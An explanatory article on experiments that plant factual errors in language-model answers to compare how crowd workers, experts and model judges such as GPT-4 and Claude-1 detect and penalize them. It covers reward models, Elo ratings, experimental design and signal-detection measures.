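# Error-injection experiments comparing human raters and model judges

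## Why researchers plant errors in answers

An error-injection experiment tests the raters who judge text written by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers deliberately put a mistake into a fluent answer and give it to the raters, who may be people or other language models. Because the researchers know what the mistake is and where it is, they can count how often raters object to it or mark the answer down. Such a mistake is called a planted error, to distinguish it from a naturally occurring error, which a model makes without being asked to.

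Raters' judgments matter because developers use them both to train language models and to rank them.

### How ratings train and rank models

Training on ratings usually takes the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a person says which is better. After collecting many such choices, developers fit a second program, the reward model, which predicts the answer a person would pick. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the standard form of the prediction. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′,

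P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward, a single number for each answer, and fitting means finding the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula has no separate term for truth, so a factual error lowers r only to the extent that raters chose against answers containing such errors. If they didn't, training does not penalize the model for making them.

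Model rankings also depend on people choosing between answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one. The site, now called Arena, reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to its *FAQ*, these votes directly shape the model rankings.

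### Crowd raters, expert raters and model judges

A crowd rater is someone whom researchers or developers hire through an online work platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, to judge answers, usually without special training. Employers tend to screen crowd raters by their work record. For instance, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) accepted native English speakers on Prolific with a 100% approval rate in earlier tasks. That rate is some evidence of diligence, but very little evidence that a person can spot a wrong date. An expert rater is someone whom researchers choose or train for the judging task, and the definition of expertise varies between studies.

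Many real raters fall somewhere between these types. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human ratings. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), it selected them using a screening test on how well they recognised and handled sensitive prompts, and their rate of agreement with the researchers on a labelling task. Arena's voters aren't hired, and they judge answers to questions they wrote themselves. Paid rating continues, though. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in the passage that ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces, mentions workers from data work platforms who help with "preference selection", among other tasks.

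Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a model judge, which is a language model prompted to score answers or choose between them. Zheng and colleagues distinguish three methods. The judge can compare two answers to a question and pick the better one or declare a tie, score a single answer, or grade with a reference solution, which helps in subjects like mathematics.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) reproduces a complete judge prompt from earlier work. The prompt gives the question and then the two answers, each between labelled markers. It instructs the judge to rate the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail of both answers, explain the evaluation, and not let the order of the answers affect it. The judge must finish with a line containing a single number, 1 or 2 for the better answer or 3 if they are equivalent. The prompt doesn't specify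 how to weigh accuracy against the other three criteria, so the judge has to decide.

A judge told to ignore the order of the answers may still be influenced by it. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend running the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time, and recording a win only if the same answer wins both times.

Language models stand in for human preference both as reward models in training and as automated evaluators, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) notes. *JudgeArena* (2026) takes 2,000 contests from Arena, replaces the visitors' votes with a model judge's choices, and computes the models' ratings from those choices. If people and model judges treat errors differently, replacing one with the other could change what training rewards and which models rank highest.

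### Pairwise comparison and the Elo rating

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or calls a tie where the study allows ties. A single comparison says little. To turn thousands of them into one number per competitor, researchers borrow the Elo rating from chess. If competitor A has rating R_A and competitor B has rating R_B, the expected win rate of A over B is

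1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Wu and Aji give the example of a player with 1200 points who meets a player with 900. The exponent is −300/400, or −0.75, and 10 to that power is about 0.178, so the stronger player's expected win rate is 1/1.178, or 84.9%. Only the gap between the ratings enters the formula, so two players at 1500 and 1200 would have the same odds. Equal ratings give 50%, a gap of 100 points gives about 64%, and a gap of 400 gives about 91%.

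One of the two common ways to calculate the ratings is the chess method, which updates them after every game. A player's new rating is R_A + K(S_A − E_A), where R_A is the old rating, E_A is the expected win rate, S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. With K at 32, the value Wu and Aji use, a 1200-point player gains about 5 points for beating a 900-point player and drops about 27 for losing. The final ratings depend a little on the order of the games, so Wu and Aji repeat the calculation 10,000 times with the games in random order.

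The other way is to fit all the ratings at once, choosing the set that makes the observed results most probable. Arena does this with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. Its curve is the same as that of the reward-model formula above, but on a different scale. Multiplying a Bradley–Terry strength by 400/ln 10 converts it to Elo points, so a difference of 1 in reward corresponds to roughly 174 Elo points.

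A leaderboard compares language models. An experiment on errors can compare kinds of answer in the same way, treating correct answers as one competitor and answers with a planted error as another. The gap between their ratings estimates how often raters would prefer the correct answers.

### What ordinary preference data cannot show

Developers already have large collections of human choices, but there are two problems with using them to check whether raters pick the more accurate answer.

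One reason to plant errors is that accurate answers differ from inaccurate ones in other ways too. An accurate answer may also be longer, more detailed, better organised or more confident in tone, and any of those features could be why raters prefer it. Length is a particular problem. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and leaves open whether human preference is ever fully independent of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reviewing earlier work, concludes that length systematically confounds human preference judgments. A confounder is related to both the supposed cause and the effect, so a researcher can mistake its influence for that of the cause.

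In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's formal account, a dataset needs examples of every combination of two features to separate their effects. In their example, complete answers usually need some elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare, and it is hard to tell which of the two features raters were responding to. Separating the effects of two features takes a great deal of data when they tend to occur together and is impossible when they always do. The problem also affects accuracy. In UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the scores for truthfulness and for following instructions have a correlation of 0.63.

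They also note that on a site like Arena, the person who votes is the one who wrote the question. Medical experts ask niche questions, get answers full of jargon, and may prefer them that way for professional reasons. Other users ask simpler questions and get simpler answers. Comparing votes across the two sets of answers would therefore confuse differences between the answers with differences between the voters.

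Statistical adjustment helps with some of this. The model behind Arena's rankings can take additional features of answers into account, and the site uses this for what it calls style control. But adjusting for a feature requires measuring it. The other problem with ordinary preference data is that it doesn't list the factual errors in each answer, and a program can't count them the way it counts words and headings.

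If a rater gives an answer about the French Revolution five out of five, the answer may be sound, or it may contain a wrong date that the rater missed. The score is the same in both cases. A researcher can have a more careful person check the answer again, but any error that both people miss will go uncounted. There is some reason to worry about this, because checking facts takes work. Hosking and colleagues argue that raters look for shortcuts and so are more likely to judge by surface qualities such as fluency than by qualities that take effort to verify.

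### What planting an error adds

When done well, planting an error deals with both problems. For example, a researcher might change the year of an event in an answer from 1987 to 1887, leaving the length, tone, layout and level of detail the same. If raters who see the altered version score it lower than comparable raters score the original, the wrong year is the only systematic difference that could explain it. The experiment provides the same answer with and without the error, which ordinary data do not. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call for "targeted interventions" on chosen features, which is the same general approach, but they focus on training better reward models and don't discuss planted errors specifically.

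Researchers also know which mistakes to look for, because they planted them. The original answer doesn't have to be perfect. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024), a test of model judges, makes this point about its own design, in which all that matters is whether the altered answer scores lower than the original. An unnoticed flaw in the original will normally be in the altered copy too, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

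The fullest statement of the reasons for planting errors comes from OpenAI. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, were training a model to write critiques of computer code, and they needed people to judge which critiques were good. They could have used ChatGPT's code just as it came. They give four objections to doing so:

- Matters of style affect which critique people prefer, so preference rates may make the model look better than it is.
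- People may struggle to check a critique that makes obscure claims.
- People may struggle to see an important problem that a critique leaves out.
- Many answers have no severe problem in them, which makes them poor material for improving critiques.

The objection about style is the confounding problem again, and the two about checking arise because nobody has a list of the bugs. To solve this, OpenAI paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as though they had found it in a code review. The people comparing critiques could then read the description and see whether each critique had caught that bug. This question is narrower than which critique is better, and it leaves less room for taste. The contractors were rating critiques of an answer rather than the answer itself, but in either case a known bug gives raters something specific to check.

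Errors that a person or a model inserts on request may not resemble the errors that models make unprompted, a limitation that McAleese and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. If the edit also makes the answer shorter or clumsier, the comparison again confounds correctness with length or style.

### Noticing, penalizing and weighing an error

Even with a perfect edit, "do raters catch errors?" is really three questions, and discussions of this research often run them together.

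The simplest use of a planted error is to test whether the rater detects it, meaning points it out. Researchers can measure this by asking directly. Hosking and colleagues had one group of raters mark each answer yes or no for specific kinds of error, while a different group gave the same answers an overall score. OpenAI likewise asked whether a critique had pointed out a particular bug, separately from how good the critique was overall.

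Researchers also plant errors to see whether the rater lowers the score. The penalty is the fall in an answer's score or win rate caused by the error. A model judge can detect a mistake and describe it correctly in its explanation but leave the score unchanged, a pattern that Doddapaneni and colleagues highlight. A person can also lower the score because something seems wrong, without being able to say what. Training and ranking depend on the penalty, since a reward model trained only on raters' choices isn't trained on what they noticed.

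Researchers also plant errors to measure how heavily raters penalize them compared with an answer's other faults. A rater might penalize a false claim and still prefer the answer that contains it to one that is correct but half as long. In Wu and Aji's 2023 experiment, crowd raters, experts and two model judges compared answers that had different faults: factual errors, short length or bad grammar. Hosking and colleagues use regression to estimate how many points of the overall score are associated with each type of error when the others are held fixed.

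How much weight an error deserves is partly a matter of values, which makes it harder to call a rater wrong. Wu and Aji mention an email that a model drafts with incorrect information. Someone who can correct the detail may still find the draft useful, so a rater who prefers it to a flawless two-line reply isn't necessarily wrong. The same choice would be much harder to defend if the error were in the dose of a medicine.

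The remedies also differ. Raters who don't notice errors need more time, more knowledge or a way to look things up, while those who notice errors but forgive them need different instructions or a separate score for accuracy. If a study records only the final choice, readers can't tell these two groups apart, and the raters described as having "missed" an error may include some who noticed it and didn't mind.

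## How a planted-error experiment is built

Researchers who plant errors in answers have to make a series of choices, most of which affect how many errors the raters appear to miss. Some choices also unintentionally give human raters an advantage over model judges, or the reverse.

### Editing an answer or writing a new one

Researchers usually make a flawed answer by editing a sound one, which produces a matched pair, meaning two versions that differ only in the planted error. In *BUMP* (2022), Ma, Cao and colleagues built 889 such pairs from news summaries. They asked crowd workers to make the smallest change that would introduce one error. One summary mentioned football clubs that needed more "homegrown players", and a worker changed "homegrown" to "foreign".

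Matched pairs rule out length and style as explanations, and they also let researchers measure two abilities separately. One is consistency, the share of pairs in which the flawed version gets the lower score. The other is the ability to sort flawed from sound summaries in a mixed set. Ma and colleagues found that the automatic scoring programs best at sorting tended not to be the most consistent. This is possible because a program can give the flawed version the lower score in every pair and still score a flawed summary of one article higher than a sound summary of another.

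The alternative is to have someone, usually a model, write a wrong answer from scratch. That answer may also be shorter or vaguer than the right one, which brings back the confounding that matched pairs remove. Faults in the test items are also harder to notice. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) describes how this went wrong in his own work. A model wrote a right and a wrong answer about each of 500 Turkish texts, and model judges chose between them. One judge picked the right answer only 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English test set. The gap had already appeared with 50 texts, and a check with a different answer-writing model seemed to confirm it.

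The effect was caused by a mistake in the setup. Ballı had set a limit of five tokens (short pieces of text) for the judges' one-letter verdicts, and the same limit had applied to the model writing the answers, so the wrong answers broke off after a few words. The effect disappeared when he corrected the limit. None of his statistical checks had caught the mistake, and he found it only by reading the answers. He now recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating anything.

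With edited answers, a program can do part of the checking. Ballı built a set of 50 sentences in which a program was supposed to change a number, but deliberately made the program skip 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its original identified all 20 unchanged sentences. This comparison only confirms that the text changed, so someone still has to confirm that the new text is false.

Editing doesn't suit every kind of error. If researchers change one step of a calculation, the later steps no longer follow from it. The researchers can either leave the contradiction for raters to find, or rewrite everything after the change, which makes the two versions differ in many places.

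### Who plants the error

A person who plants errors by hand can judge whether each one is plausible, but this is slow, and people don't always follow the instructions. When Ma and colleagues asked for specific kinds of error, 16% of the edits were of a different kind. The errors were hard to spot, however. On a scale where 50% is guessing, automatic scoring programs reached 50–70% on the hand-edited summaries, compared with 70–84% on earlier collections of model-written summaries.

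Models can plant errors with little human effort, but someone has to check them. Doddapaneni and colleagues had students examine every error that GPT-4-Turbo planted, because the model sometimes made the wrong kind of change or described an error that it hadn't put in the answer. Odd wording can also make a planted error easier to spot. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tests AI review systems on contradictions that a model inserted into scientific papers, acknowledges this risk. The systems did even worse on real mistakes than on the inserted ones. This fits the idea that planted errors are easier to find, although real mistakes could be harder for other reasons.

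One model can also plant the errors and then judge them. GPT-4-Turbo did both for Doddapaneni and colleagues, and it wrote the sound answers as well. Such a model might catch an error more easily because it recognises its own wording, or it might miss the error because it shares the misconception that made it seem plausible.

There is little evidence on how much it matters if the model that plants the errors is also one of the judges. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4.1 planted errors in medical reports and then showed no particular advantage over other models at finding them. In *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro planted errors in scientific papers. When five models then searched for the errors, GPT 5 came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, so the models that planted errors were not always better at finding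 them. Still, the simplest solution is to plant the errors with a model that won't be one of the judges.

### Kinds of error

The kind of error determines what a rater needs to catch it. The first four examples below come from Doddapaneni and colleagues, and the last is invented.

| Kind of error | Example | What a rater can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1987 becomes 1887 | Know the date or look it up |
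| Swapped entity | Poland becomes London | Know the subject, or notice that a city has replaced a country |
| Reversed fact | "will have" becomes "won't have" | Know the subject or compare with the rest of the answer |
| Broken reasoning step | 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 2 + 3 = 6 | Redo the step |
| Invented name | The answer credits a historian who never existed | Search, and find nothing |

Invented names are a special case because a failed search doesn't prove the person never existed. A rater without access to sources can only judge whether the name sounds plausible. An experiment that relied on invented names would therefore partly measure how suspicious raters are.

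Errors also differ in where the false material comes from. Ma and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it reuses something from the source article, and extrinsic if it brings in something new. In one summary, a worker changed the value of a drug seizure from $105 million to $250 million. This error is intrinsic because the article gives the weight of the cocaine as 250 kilograms. The scoring programs had particular trouble with intrinsic errors.

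Omissions are even harder to plant without changing anything else, because removing a fact also shortens the answer. In the radiology experiment, model judges found most of the false findings that GPT-4.1 had added, but they undercounted omissions whenever a report had more than one.

An average over all kinds of faults can hide a complete failure on one kind. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports on faults planted in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. The automatic grader that came with the tasks caught 91% of the faults overall but accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check.

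### Severity and TruthBench's ladder

If the errors are too easy, people and models will both catch nearly all of them, and any gap between the two will be invisible. The same happens if the errors are so obscure that nobody catches them. One solution is to produce several versions of each answer, from harmless to badly wrong. TruthBench, a tool that Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) present in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, does this automatically:

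1. A model paraphrases a correct reference answer. The paraphrase is version A0.
2. A program marks the facts in A0, such as names and quantities, and drops those that already appear in the question.
3. A model ranks the remaining facts by importance. The program keeps the top share, for instance 80%, and divides them into four groups, each a mixture of more and less important facts.
4. A model falsifies one group at a time. A1 contains the first group of errors, A2 adds the second, and so on up to A4.

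Gatti Pinheiro writes in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, that by A4, 80% of the facts are different.

The paper's example question is which country the United States won its independence from. A0 is a correct paragraph about Independence Day. A1 moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and A2 changes the year to 1781. A3 turns the federal holiday into "an unofficial event". A4 has the colonies freed from Spanish rather than British rule.

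A ladder tests whether scores keep falling as the answers get worse, which a single pair can't show. But the example has two problems. Only A4 gets the actual question wrong, so a rater could defend giving A1 to A3 full marks for answering it. A1 also contradicts itself, since it places the adoption on August 5 but dates a vote "two days earlier, on July 2". An attentive rater could catch that without knowing any history. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that some of their edits leave the core of an answer intact and that others create contradictions.

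Gharsallah and colleagues also tested whether the model's errors were as good as a person's. A human expert wrote rival versions for 20 questions, and two evaluators compared them without knowing which were the expert's. Excluding A0, 82.5% of the 80 comparisons were ties, and they conclude that the pipeline is not inferior to the expert. However, the two evaluators agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (κ = 0.113, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With so few questions and so little agreement, this is fairly weak evidence that the two kinds of error are interchangeable.

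### Checking the items

Someone has to confirm that each planted error is false and that nothing else gives it away. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) describes a good set of checks. Annotators checked samples of the altered text to see whether each was false, fluent and self-consistent, and almost all passed. A separate measurement showed how little each differed from the original. TruthBench's A1 version of Independence Day would have failed the self-consistency check.

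Flaws already in the answer matter little when researchers only compare the scores of a matched pair, but much more when raters have to point out errors, because a rater who reports a real mistake the researchers didn't know about gets no credit for it. Xi and colleagues therefore planted errors only in papers that had passed peer review at a 2025 conference. They also chose papers that first appeared online after January 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training, because a model that had memorised the original could notice the change without understanding why it was wrong.

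*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about handing these checks to a model. Tang and Qu used pairs of sentences that test grammar, with one sentence in each pair labelled acceptable and the other unacceptable. Many native speakers had already judged every pair. Tang and Qu then asked three models to validate the labels, either by choosing the better sentence or by rating each sentence separately.

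Most of the labels were right, so a validator could score well by almost never objecting. On the English pairs, the models that chose between the sentences agreed with the majority of people 94–95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But when at most half of the human judges supported a label, these models caught the problem in only 9–20% of cases, compared with 47% for a single person. These catch rates are rough because there were only 19 such pairs in English.

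Tang and Qu then tested ten other models on the English pairs and a larger French set. Among pairs whose labels people supported, those that the main validator had flagged as doubtful were 18.9 percentage points harder for the ten models than those it had accepted. Deleting everything the validator had flagged raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number of pairs at random made no difference. A repeat in Dutch found a gap of 13.4 points. Tang and Qu suggest that models learn from similar text and so reject the same sentences, but they didn't test this explanation, and the ten models were all fairly small.

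This result applies to factual errors only by analogy, but it is worrying for anyone comparing people with model judges. A validating model that doesn't recognise a planted error as false will reject the item. If researchers then delete the item, they remove the kind of error that other models might also miss, and the remaining set will overstate the model judges' accuracy. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to people instead of deleting them.

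### Edits that add no error

Raters may mark down an edited answer because the edit reads awkwardly rather than because it is false. A control edit tests for this by changing the wording without adding an error, so a fair rater should give the same score.

Doddapaneni and colleagues collected 516 control edits. Some were meant as errors, but the students decided they didn't deserve a lower score. The others were paraphrases by a different model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4-Turbo changed its score on 29% of the control edits with one prompt and on 4% with another, so a judge's sensitivity to harmless edits can depend on its prompt.

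Ideally, a control edit changes about as many words as the error does, in the same part of the answer. If the error is a single altered date, a paraphrase of the whole answer is a poor control. Many experiments have no control edits. Gharsallah and colleagues name them as a natural next step for TruthBench, which currently shows whether scores fall when facts change, but not whether they would also fall if only the wording changed.

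### What raters do, and under what conditions

Raters can choose the better of two answers, score one answer, or flag errors. Choosing reveals even a slight preference. But the two versions in a matched pair differ in only one place, so a rater who sees them side by side and notices this knows where to look. Ordinary answers differ in many places, so the experiment may make raters seem more careful than they are in practice.

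Researchers can avoid this by showing each rater only one version and comparing average scores. The scale then has to be fine enough to register a small penalty. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that model judges did slightly better with a 1-to-5 scale than with a 1-to-3 scale.

Raters asked to flag errors know that there may be errors to find. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 was poor at finding flaws when asked for a general review of a paper, but better when asked specifically for errors. So a flagging task probably overstates what the same rater would catch while scoring answers normally.

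Comparing people and models also requires giving both the same working conditions. Tang and Qu, for example, reused the human raters' instructions when they asked models to choose between sentences. But researchers have to handle answer order differently. They can show a model judge both orders in separate sessions, as Doddapaneni and colleagues did, because it keeps no memory between them. A person would remember, so researchers have to show the two orders to different people.

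Human raters and model judges should also have access to the same sources. If the model judge has a correct reference answer, its task becomes comparing two texts, so people need the same reference. Time is harder to equalize, because people who earn a fixed amount per item have a reason to hurry, and ten minutes doesn't mean the same thing for a model. Researchers can probably do no better than report how long people took and how much text the model was allowed to write.

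Even small differences in presentation can have a large effect. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five model judges restaurant recommendations to accept or reject, with customer reviews as evidence. Each review was labeled with the restaurant's name in one condition but not in the other. When a recommendation came with a long account of how an assistant had checked it, one judge, Qwen3-Next, rejected 96% of the correct recommendations without the labels and 65% with them. If people had worked with the labels and the model without them, the effect of the labels could easily have been mistaken for a difference between people and models.

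### Misses, false alarms and d′

The miss rate is the share of planted errors that a rater doesn't penalize or doesn't detect, and studies define it differently. Depending on the task, Doddapaneni and colleagues count a miss when the score stays the same, when the judge fails to choose the sound answer, or when the judge gives a flawed answer full marks. For Xi and colleagues, the miss rate depends on how many guesses the model gets. GPT 5 had the planted error among its top three guesses for 19.2% of the papers and among its top ten for 39.1%, so its miss rate was about 81% with three guesses and 61% with ten.

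A low miss rate isn't enough to show that a rater is good. Someone who objects to every answer misses nothing. Researchers therefore also need the false-alarm rate, the share of sound answers that a rater objects to. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formula:

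d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of planted errors that the rater catches, or 1 minus the miss rate. The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the rater objects to flawed and sound answers equally often.

Suppose Anna and Ben each read 100 flawed answers and 100 sound ones, and each catches 80 of the errors. Anna also objects to 10 of the sound answers, and Ben to 50.

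- Anna's d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12.
- Ben's d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.50) = 0.84 − 0 = 0.84.

Both have a miss rate of 20%, but Anna is much better at telling flawed answers from sound ones. Ben keeps up with her only by complaining more. A second number, the criterion, measures this readiness to complain:

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)).

A positive c means the rater is reluctant to object, and a negative c means the rater objects readily. Anna's c is 0.22 and Ben's is −0.42.

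In Chen and colleagues' condition without labels, the five judges together caught 99% of the planted errors when they saw only a recommendation, and 100% when it came with a detailed account of the assistant's checks. False alarms rose from 39% to 60%. Sensitivity hardly changed (d′ went from 2.42 to 2.66), but the criterion c fell from −0.94 to −1.59. The judges had become more inclined to flag recommendations without becoming much better at telling good ones from bad ones. The miss rate alone would have suggested a small improvement.

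The formula for d′ fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a study of people looking for hazards in photographs, uses a common correction that replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. With this correction, a rater who catches 50 errors out of 50 gets a hit rate of 0.99 and a z of 2.33, while one who catches 500 out of 500 gets 0.999 and 3.09. People usually judge far fewer items than models do, so the correction can produce a difference in d′ that comes only from the number of items.

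The formula also assumes that the rater's impressions of flawed answers vary as much as those of sound answers. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative measure that drops this assumption, but estimating it requires more than yes-or-no judgments, such as the rater's confidence ratings.

### One item from start to finish

Suppose that researchers want an item about the race to the South Pole. The question is how close the race was, and the sound answer reads:

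> Roald Amundsen's Norwegian party reached the Pole about five weeks before Robert Falcon Scott's British party, which arrived on 17 January 1912. Scott and his four companions all died on the return journey. A search party found their last camp in November 1912.

The experimenters first consider changing the date of Scott's arrival at the Pole to 1913. But the search party would then have found his last camp before he reached the Pole, and a rater could notice this without knowing anything about the expedition. So they change the length of Amundsen's lead instead, because the question asks for it and nothing else in the answer contradicts the new figure.

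| Version | Opening of the answer |
|---|---|
| Sound answer | "...reached the Pole about five weeks before..." |
| Planted error | "...reached the Pole about nine weeks before..." |
| Control edit | "...reached the Pole roughly five weeks before..." |

Both edits replace one word in the same phrase. Two people then check every claim against reference works. Amundsen reached the South Pole on 14 December 1911, 34 days (about five weeks) before Scott, so "five" is right and "nine" is wrong.

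Each human rater sees one of the three versions, scores it from 1 to 10, and then reads a second page that asks whether anything in the answer is false. Asking about errors first would lead raters to look for them while scoring. The model judge gets the same instructions in the same order, sees each version in a separate session, and can't search the web unless the human raters can.

If people give the sound answer an average of 7.8, the control edit 7.7 and the flawed version 7.2, the penalty is 0.6 points relative to the sound answer and 0.5 relative to the control edit. The second comparison is fairer because both versions contain an edit. If, on the second page, 40% of the people who saw "nine weeks" object to it and 5% of those who saw "roughly five weeks" object to that, the miss rate is 60%, the false-alarm rate is 5%, and d′ is −0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.4. The researchers would then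 calculate the same figures for the model judge and repeat the process for many other items, since people or models might know the subject of any single item unusually well.

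## The same flawed answers rated by crowd workers, experts, GPT-4 and Claude

*Style Over Substance*, which Wu and Aji released as a preprint in 2023 and published in 2025, is the best-known experiment to test people and models on the same planted errors. Crowd raters, expert raters and two model judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1, all chose between answers from the same set, and their choices differed a great deal. Both models are long obsolete, so their results don't describe today's model judges.

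### Forty questions and twelve kinds of answer

Wu and Aji started with a public set of 80 questions for testing chatbots. They dropped the questions on mathematics, coding and numerical estimation because raters would have needed special skills, and those on role-play and creative writing because tastes differ. That left 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress.

GPT-4 then answered each question in six ways:

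- correctly
- with one minor factual error
- with about three minor factual errors
- with about three major factual errors
- correctly, but with the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English
- correctly, but with the bad grammar of an intermediate learner

GPT-4 wrote each of these at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50, which makes 12 kinds of answer. The prompts for factual errors differed only in the number of errors and in the word "minor" or "major", and all allowed made-up names, wrong numbers, incorrect facts and incorrect suggestions. GPT-4 sometimes omitted an error it was asked to include, so Wu and Aji read every answer and edited those that didn't fit.

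Their examples for the stress question are all short ones:

| Kind of answer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Correct | Regular exercise, a healthy diet, enough sleep, meditation, and support from friends, family or a professional |
| Minor errors | Tennis, yoga or running a marathon; ten hours' sleep, three full meals and no caffeine; meditation guided by "a professional like John Zen" |
| Major errors | Ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, the seminars of a Dr. Monty Farquhar, and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga |
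| Spelling mistakes | Sound advice that begins "Whenevr feeling stressed, always remember to take deep breathes" |
| Bad grammar | Sound advice that begins "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly" |

GPT-4 wrote each version from scratch, so the versions aren't matched pairs and differ in much more than the errors. The answer with major errors has none of the useful advice in the correct one, so a rater could reject it as useless without checking any facts. The experiment also has no control edits.

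The errors also vary in how easy they are to notice. Most readers would doubt that ten cups of coffee will calm them down without having to look it up. John Zen is harder to rule out, and ten hours' sleep is questionable advice rather than a false statement. So the major errors are worse than the minor ones and probably also easier to spot.

### Who did the rating

Each of the 12 kinds of answer was compared with every other kind on all 40 questions, in both orders. With 66 pairings, 40 questions and two orders, that makes 5,280 comparisons.

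The crowd raters were 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Wu and Aji accepted only people in the United States who had completed more than 5,000 tasks with a success rate of at least 99%. Each worker could do at most 20 comparisons, and the average was 14, which means each comparison got one worker's vote. Workers saw the question with the two answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. They couldn't submit a choice for the first 20 seconds. This delay stops people from clicking straight through, but most adults would need closer to a minute to read two 100-word answers.

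The experts were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, who attended two tutorials on how to judge the answers. So they were trained readers of English, rather than specialists in the questions' subjects or professional fact-checkers. Because experts cost more, they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Each judged ten in about 20 minutes.

The model judges were GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) and Claude-1.3, which Wu and Aji call Claude-1. Both received the judge prompt described earlier. Wu and Aji included Claude-1 because GPT-4 had written the answers and might favor them.

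### Correct answers against wrong ones

Wu and Aji calculated a separate set of Elo ratings from each group's choices, with every kind of answer starting at 1000. The 100-word answers ended up as follows:

| 100-word answer | Crowd | Experts | Claude-1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1320 | 1482 |
| One minor error | 1074 | 1137 | 1265 | 1415 |
| Several minor errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1182 | 1206 |
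| Several major errors | 1025 | 892 | 979 | 861 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1126 | 1213 |
| Bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 904 | 771 |

Every group rated the correct answers highest, but the groups differed in how far below them they rated the flawed answers. This table gives the expected rate at which each group would choose the correct answer over a flawed one of the same length, counting a tie as half a win. The rates come from applying the Elo formula to the gap in rating points, shown in brackets.

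| Correct answer against one with... | Crowd | Experts | Claude-1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor error | 52% (17) | 54% (25) | 58% (55) | 60% (67) |
| Several minor errors | 58% (59) | 69% (138) | 69% (138) | 83% (276) |
| Several major errors | 59% (66) | 83% (270) | 88% (341) | 97% (621) |

A single minor error, such as an invented name or wrong number in a 100-word answer, made little difference to the ratings from any of the four groups, so the experiment gives hardly any evidence of a gap between people and models on errors of this kind.

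GPT-4 would choose a correct answer over one with several major errors 97 times in 100, Claude-1 88 times, the experts 83 times and the crowd 59 times. The crowd's figure is low, and it also depends little on how severe the errors are. Crowd raters took off 59 points for several minor errors and 66 for several major ones. If Floga and the ten cups of coffee are typical of the major errors, it's hard to blame this on a lack of time to look things up.

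These percentages are inferred from the ratings, not counted directly. Long correct answers were compared with long answers containing major errors only 80 times, whereas each rating from the crowd or a model judge draws on 880 comparisons with answers of all kinds. Wu and Aji acknowledge that 40 questions may not represent the full range of what people ask. They kept the number low mainly because of the cost of the ratings.

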